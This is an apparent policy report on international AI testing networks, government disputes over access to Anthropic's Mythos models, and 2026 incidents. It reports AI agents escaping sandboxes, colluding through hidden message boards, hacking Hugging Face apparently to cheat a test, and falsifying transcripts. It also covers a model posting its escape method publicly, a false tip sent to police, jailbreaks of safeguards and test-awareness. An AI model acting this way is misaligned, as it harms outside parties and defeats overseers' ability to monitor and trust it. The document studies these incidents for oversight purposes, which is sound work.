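The network's third joint test, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two parts. The United States again did not take part, although the testers used its institute's version of one of the hacking tests.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. On average, one agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent, well below the scores in the earlier test of conversations.

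These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it could not operate the tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English ended in this kind of execution failure. A more capable agent would fail less often for this reason, but might also complete more of the malicious tasks.

AI graders did worse on these tasks than on conversations. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The agents sometimes seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity as asked, and then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. Its behaviour in the test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

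Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. Its institute ran the tests with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirmed. They gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier tasks, with ten attempts at each. Each institute then changed different settings while keeping the rest constant.

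The choice of test affected the success rate more than any setting did. The number of attempts also mattered. On the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 57 per cent. An institute that allowed only one attempt could easily have recorded a model as unable to do a task it could do.

Another setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced Model E's success rate and left Model F's unchanged. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same results, reports that it reduced Model F's success rate and left Model E's unchanged. One of the two must be wrong, and a government that read only the summary would not know about the conflict.

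### A new name and a common guide

In December 2025, after meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's work changed less than its name, because the joint tests had always put more weight on methods than on judging particular models.

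The members have different reasons for taking part. The British announcement emphasised public trust and AI adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American institute's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

In February 2026 the network published a consensus of eight points, all of them hard to dispute. Evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable, estimate performance realistically, check its quality, report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings plainly, give estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

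The members left five questions open. Besides information sharing, they had not settled what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, or whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Without such a theory, it is hard to say what score should make a government act.

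The members completed their first guide to best practice in July 2026, 20 months after their first meeting. It appeared as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for outside organisations that run existing tests and score them automatically. These evaluators should:

- record the model version, the provider, the settings, and whether safeguards were on;
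- refine their prompts on one part of the test questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report the score only on questions they have kept apart;
- make several attempts at each question and report the uncertainty;
- check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of answers;
- keep full records, and search them for cheating or signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The guide calls for scoring every model by the same rules, but lets evaluators adapt their prompts to find out the most each model can do. Under the guide, the American and British reading scores of 2024 could still have differed by nine points, but readers would have known why.

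The guide does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, expert assessments, studies of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. Some of these are among the most important tests for dangerous capabilities. A simulated network attack is a test of an agent, and finding out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon takes an uplift study. The network says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and it plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

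Individual members have proposed answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except about jailbreaking methods and hazardous biological or cyber data. France's institute recommended starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change that decision.

### Unequal members

The institutes differ greatly in what they can test, although comparable figures for staff and budgets are scarce. Britain's institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that Congress give the US centre at least $84 million a year.

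Access to models probably matters more than size. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with UK AISI voluntarily, and the institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These arrangements are with the British institute, not with the network, and companies can end voluntary cooperation. In 2026 British access to American models came into dispute.

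The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre announced agreements with those three companies in May 2026.

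Under the same mandate, CAISI must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. This puts the centre in an awkward position within the network. It is the official contact for most of the leading developers, but if it shared evidence of a dangerous capability, another member's government might use that evidence to restrict an American product. The centre has been more active in writing standards than in joint testing. It missed two of the three joint tests, but the guide of July 2026 builds on a draft by NIST, its parent agency.

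Some other members have less access but more legal authority. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and South Korea's AI law came into force in January 2026, as the World Internet Conference noted. Kenya has made a more specialised contribution, writing ten fraud tasks for the test of agents and supplying expertise in Kiswahili.

### China and everyone else

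The largest gap in the network's coverage is China, where companies develop the best open-weight models. China has its own testing bodies. The World Internet Conference lists safety tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a framework for managing frontier risks that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI updated in July 2026. An industry alliance has organised a safety commitment for Chinese companies to sign, and the government has issued separate rules for generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and agents. None of the Chinese bodies belongs to the network, so its members have no regular channel for learning what those bodies find.

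The members therefore test Chinese models from outside. Besides Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the American centre has evaluated several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST's list of releases shows. The members test the main Chinese companies' public releases fairly regularly, at least for hacking, but cannot test models that the companies use only internally.

Chinese officials may also distrust the results. CAISI's mandate describes this work as assessing "adversary" systems, and includes a search for backdoors and foreign influence. Even if its tests are sound, they could fail to persuade Beijing to act. Britain's institute joined the American one in testing Kimi K3, but Britain is a US ally.

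Coverage is also thin in much of the rest of the world. People from the Beijing institute and the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, which graded each country on 22 indicators. The top two of five grades counted as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries earned these grades on 51 per cent of the indicators for laws and institutions, but only 34 per cent of those for technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than two in five countries had such arrangements for adversarial testing and for testing whole systems. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11.

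Fourteen of the countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods, while seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. This is consistent with the network's output, which includes three joint tests and a guide but no alarm system. However, the comparison is not completely independent evidence, because network membership counted towards a country's grade for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods.

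### Common methods and common mistakes

Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they can also lead every institute to miss the same thing. In the 2024 maths test, the three teams discovered a problem because they had set up their tests separately and got different scores. If they had all used Singapore's original code, they would probably have reported about 90 per cent and had no reason to look for a mistake.

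The later exercises had less of this protection. In the second, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes independently graded the answers in their own languages. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, but a fault in the original set-up could still have affected the results in the other eight languages.

Good common settings can also become outdated. The 2025 hacking tests limited the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, although the testers cautioned that more capable models might benefit. By 2026, UK AISI had found that raising computing limits changed both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. If the network had made the 2025 limit a permanent standard, all its members could have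 underestimated newer models at the same time.

Shared software is a further risk, because models might learn to recognise it. In April 2026 an agent that UK AISI had placed in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, despite measures to prevent this. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that recognised a common test platform could behave unusually well for every institute that used it, so their matching results would be misleading. There is no evidence that this has happened across the network, but it would be hard to detect from the scores alone.

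The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges in its guide that automated scoring encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they most need to know. It recommends checking a sample of the scores against human judgement, which would reveal grading errors but not dangers that the test questions don't cover.

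The best approach is probably to standardise how institutes score and report their tests, while letting them write many of their own tasks. Private tasks are harder for developers to train on, whether deliberately or by accident, but outsiders cannot easily compare or check them. Each institute could therefore run a short common test alongside its private ones. Different results on the common test would suggest a difference in set-up, as they did in 2024, and the private tests might find dangers that the common one misses.

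## Claude Mythos and which governments could test it

An institute can only test a model it has access to. In 2026 several governments argued over access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which were far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The information Anthropic published about the first, Claude Mythos Preview, shows roughly how long outsiders took to learn of its hacking ability.

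### From internal use to announcement

The model showed signs of unusual general ability while Anthropic was still training it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24. One early version broke out of a restricted computer when a tester told it to, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

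The hacking ability became clear over the next few weeks. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described what Anthropic had found over the previous month, so the company probably recognised the danger in early March. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, not from specific training in hacking, so a developer who was not looking for it could have missed it.

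One test measured how often models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, already fixed in a newer version, into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran each model on roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs.

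The model also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic estimated that it had found thousands of serious ones, although the estimate rests partly on extrapolation. Experts had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent. Epoch AI compared about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in developing attacks.

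Before the announcement, Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, but it did not publish the governments' names or the dates. On April 7 it published its findings and said it would not release the model generally. Instead, Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. About 50 organisations, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), had access by late April, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Within days of the launch, senior US financial officials met the heads of major banks to discuss the risk, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

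Anthropic took 42 days to go from wide internal use to a public warning. That is quick compared with the months open-weight models take to catch up, but the warning depended on one company's judgement. Anthropic noted that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to hold the model back. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that little would compel the next developer to show the same restraint.

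When Anthropic announced the model, over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping software maintainers, and it allowed up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. By the shortest estimates, open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by about four months, so a similar open model could appear before some of those periods end.

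### What the British institute found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the government bodies that tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

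The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts rather than the industrial ones. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access.

Critics mocked Anthropic's warnings about its model as marketing. AISI's test results mattered partly because they gave governments evidence from an organisation that was not selling the model.

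An institute needs continuing access to a model, because what it learns from one version may be out of date about a month later. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

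### Europe waits for access

The EU was much slower to get access. In May, Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A European Commission spokesperson said that once the EU's AI Office could enforce its rules in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

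By late May, Commission officials were planning to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that ENISA would join Glasswing. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing a Mythos model until September 10, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The model was Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1.

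| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since wide internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| Around early March | Anthropic recognises the hacking ability | Roughly 10 to 20 |
| Before April 7 | Outside testers, including government bodies, get access | Under 42 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| Within days of April 7 | US officials meet bank chiefs | Just over 42 |
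| June 1 | Bloomberg reports that ENISA will get access | 97 |
| September 10 | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | 198 |

The 101-day delay between the last two events had more than one cause. A US export block, described below, was in force for only 18 of those days, but Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners with the US government after the block ended. Ordinary negotiation may also have caused some of the delay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, reached ENISA within about a week of its release.

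ENISA's access mainly helped with defence, while AISI used its access to measure what the model could do. A government without defensive access will be slower to fix its systems, and one that cannot run its own tests has to trust someone else's account of the danger. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that the EU had to ask a private American company for permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure.

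### The American block on foreign users

The US government also wanted more access to Mythos, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House in mid-April to discuss access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone without limiting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

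The conflict became more serious in June. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

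The department did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found only a few minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could find. This account comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. According to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the warning had come from Amazon, a major partner of Anthropic.

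AISI had been looking for the same kind of weakness. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a model to find its flaws), said on June 9 that he and a colleague had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that the order prevented AISI from helping Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities that worried the US government.

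On June 26 the administration allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. By then OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

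### American testers first

American testers gained a more regular role while foreign access was uncertain. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. The administration had reportedly considered 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August the administration had completed the resulting framework for testing whether advanced models can hack. The framework covers only closed models, and the White House might never publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

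The framework may also be less voluntary than it seems. CNBC's sources said the government had begun deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House still called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Publicly, the government said that no country could deal with the risks alone and that it needed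 evidence from its own tests to make policy. It added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites press reports that AISI would not get access to these models. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American testers had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report.

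A senior US official said that Washington wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, so unless American testers had gone first, the policy was either new or unevenly applied.

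The *Telegraph* reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account appeared in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### How one government can shut out the rest

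Washington used a legal order in June, but in September it apparently needed only to ask. AISI tests models before release only because developers agree to it, so it had no right to insist on access when they stopped agreeing. The companies also had good reason to comply with Washington's request, having seen it force Anthropic to switch off its two best models in a day.

The international network of safety institutes doesn't solve this problem, because its members all depend on the same few companies and on one government's tolerance to test unreleased American models. This makes them less independent than they look. Losing access would affect all the foreign members at once, however different their methods were.

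Testing the public version of a restricted model only partly solves this problem. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign institute could test Fable after its release, but where Fable's safeguards intervened, the institute would learn more about the safeguards than about what Mythos can do.

A paper published by the University of Surrey recommended that Britain negotiate guaranteed access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have to be firmer than the April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes, which did not prevent the September request. CEPS wanted the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking ability itself. That would help with open-weight models, but not with a closed model that the developer withholds. An international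 body would face the same obstacle unless the United States gave it a right of access and continued to honour it.

### Whether one good tester is enough

Foreign testers arguably add little. Detection is close to a best-shot good, so the best tester matters most. Anthropic itself recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and there is no public evidence that a government noticed it first. American testers have agreements with the main developers and can draw on secret intelligence. If they find a danger and warn their allies promptly, a second test abroad may only repeat their findings.

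The tests of Fable 5's safeguards suggest the opposite. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal bypass, one that works for a wide range of hacking tasks. Yet on the day of the release, Davies reported "substantial progress" towards one. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic later said that the American centre, then called CAISI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". These findings can both be true, since strong safeguards can still have weaknesses, but a government that heard only one of them would see the risk differently from one that heard both.

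Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its own evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. If, hypothetically, American testers caught 80 per cent of serious problems and British testers independently caught 60 per cent, together they would miss 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 20 per cent for the American testers alone. The benefit would be smaller if both groups tended to miss the same problems.

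A single tester also has to share what it finds. The United States wants to secure its own systems first, which implies that other countries should wait for at least some information. Many of the flaws are in operating systems and browsers that Britain and the United States both use, so a British discovery could protect American systems too. Chatham House argued that excluding allies and foreign institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a shared crisis. It also noted that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If so, the United States could have an intelligence reason to keep a head start, though officials did not give that reason for the September request.

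### Whether wider access makes leaks more likely

Leaks are a more serious concern. In April Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, when only about 50 organisations were using it, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Suppose that each organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker misuse its access. The chance of at least one such breach is

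*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of organisations. With 50 organisations this is about 39 per cent, and with 120 it is about 70 per cent, so the White House had a plausible reason to oppose the April expansion. But adding AISI as a fifty-first organisation would raise the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. Even if AISI were five times as likely as the others to have a breach, the increase would be about 3 points.

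The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a government institute might be a more attractive target than a typical company or a more careful user. The harm would also depend on what leaked. Anthropic cut off every user in June, but it could not recall model weights or a list of unpatched flaws once stolen. AISI can run its hacking tests on simulated networks without receiving such a list.

Letting American testers go first is easier to defend than letting them test alone. If they finished early in the 30 days before release, AISI could still test the model before the public had it, and the delay would do little harm. If they used the whole period, AISI would start at release, and British defenders would lose up to a month of the time they have before open-weight models catch up.

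## Two 2026 incidents and how long they took to come to light

The dispute over Mythos was about who could test a model before its release. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic interfered with other people's computer systems while the companies were still training, testing or using the models internally. Enough dates are public to work out roughly who knew about each incident and when.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

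In July, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time | Days since May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | During training, agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | Apparently nobody | 0 |
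| Around May 26 | Agents get internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | A team at OpenAI | 13 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security staff | 45 |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's incident leaders, in part | 52–53 |
| July 8 | A day after OpenAI resumes testing, agents get back onto the internet | Apparently nobody | 56 |
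| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest | 59–61 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it | The public, but not whose agents they were | 64 |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff | 67 |
| July 20 | OpenAI recognises its own role and tells Hugging Face | Both companies | 68 |
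| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public | 69 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public | 105 |
| September 16 | Reuters reports new evidence about May 13 | The public | 126 |

Milder signs of trouble appeared before May 13. Agents first saved a file of their own in an internal software store on April 20, and on May 12 they began leaving messages there for other agents, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

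Accounts differ on some of the July dates. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), Hugging Face dated the hacking from July 9 and found that an agent had been in its systems for about two and a half days before the main attack. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. By OpenAI's later dates, the alert on July 19 came 11 days after the renewed internet access on July 8.

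### Where the time went

The incident can be divided into stages, although some of them overlap.

| Stage | Who | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the first unauthorised internet access | A team at OpenAI | Around May 26 | About 0 |
| Make its importance clear to incident leaders | OpenAI staff | May 26 to after July 5 | More than 40 |
| Detect and announce the intrusion | Hugging Face | July 11 to July 16 | 5 |
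| Trace the intrusion to OpenAI's models | Both companies | July 11 to July 20 | 9 |
| Tell the public whose models they were | OpenAI | July 20 to July 21 | 1 |
| Stop all training and use of the main model | OpenAI | July 20 to July 25 | 5 |
| Publish the wider activity of May 13 | Outside researcher and Reuters | May 13 to September 16 | 126 |

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem almost immediately, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, as OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The team that saw the board in May and the staff who responded to the June alert already knew about it. The leaders fixed the security flaw they had found and let testing resume two days later.

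Stopping the test after the June 27 alert would have ended it 14 days before the intrusion, and keeping it closed after July 5 would have ended it 6 days before. Both mistakes were harder to see at the time, because an outage in a software store looks like an ordinary security problem and the staff had no similar earlier case to compare it with. OpenAI nevertheless accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

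Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker, announcing the attack within five days of the start date OpenAI gives, or within seven days of the start date Hugging Face gives. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said its own AI tools had been essential in detecting and investigating the breach, but that the company still did not know which model was responsible. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites Reuters as reporting that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised the agent as its own.

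The two companies then took several days to connect what they knew. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 20 OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

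Shutting the models down also took time. OpenAI believed by July 23 that it had stopped all work with the family of models involved, but on July 29, 64 days after the first sighting in May, it found another version still in use.

### What outsiders found

OpenAI invited outside investigators on July 29, nine days after it recognised its role. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

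The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, while the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had seen altered the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but the discrepancy matters to any inspector who would have to rely on a company's transcripts.

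The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators wrote that the removals were not important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions.

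More importantly, their work did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Before the intrusion, the longest delay was inside the company, and the public has only the company's account of it.

In September another outsider, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13 and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The August reports had left this out. He thought the agents were looking for a way in, although there is no evidence that they succeeded at that stage. 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* summarises the Reuters report and adds that two outside experts found the evidence consistent with the agents' known behaviour. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of May 13 and had privately informed Hugging Face.

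Both sides are partly right. OpenAI's August report did mention May 13, but it described only an agent using one exposed account to look for a file. According to the report, the first confirmed case of OpenAI's agents writing a file to an outside platform was on May 26, which is hard to reconcile with the new evidence.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that noticing the activity in May might have prevented the July attack. This is plausible, but only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access less than two weeks later, and that was not enough to prevent the attack.

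Outsiders also exposed other cases. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI's staff did not realise that its agents might have been involved in malicious activity on RubyGems, a public software repository, until the Nightingale Collective published its findings. In a separate case, agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

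There appears to be no public date for a formal notice to the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face itself. The Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI*. This might mean that officials learned a lot early on, or that they contacted the companies after reading the news.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

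On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, an internal research model and other models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, or at least hurried its publication.

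On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. From May onwards, its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

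| Event | When it happened | When the affected body learned of it | Days until the public report of October 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unintended actions on websites | May | Not public | 131 to 161 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | 70 to 100 |

The figures are ranges because only the months are known. The two-month delay includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to tell the police, so it is unclear which took longer.

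Victims are much less able to detect cases like this. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its servers, but the police had one false message and no particular reason to suspect an AI model. Small incidents are useful warnings because they do little harm, but they may never come to light unless the developer searches its own records.

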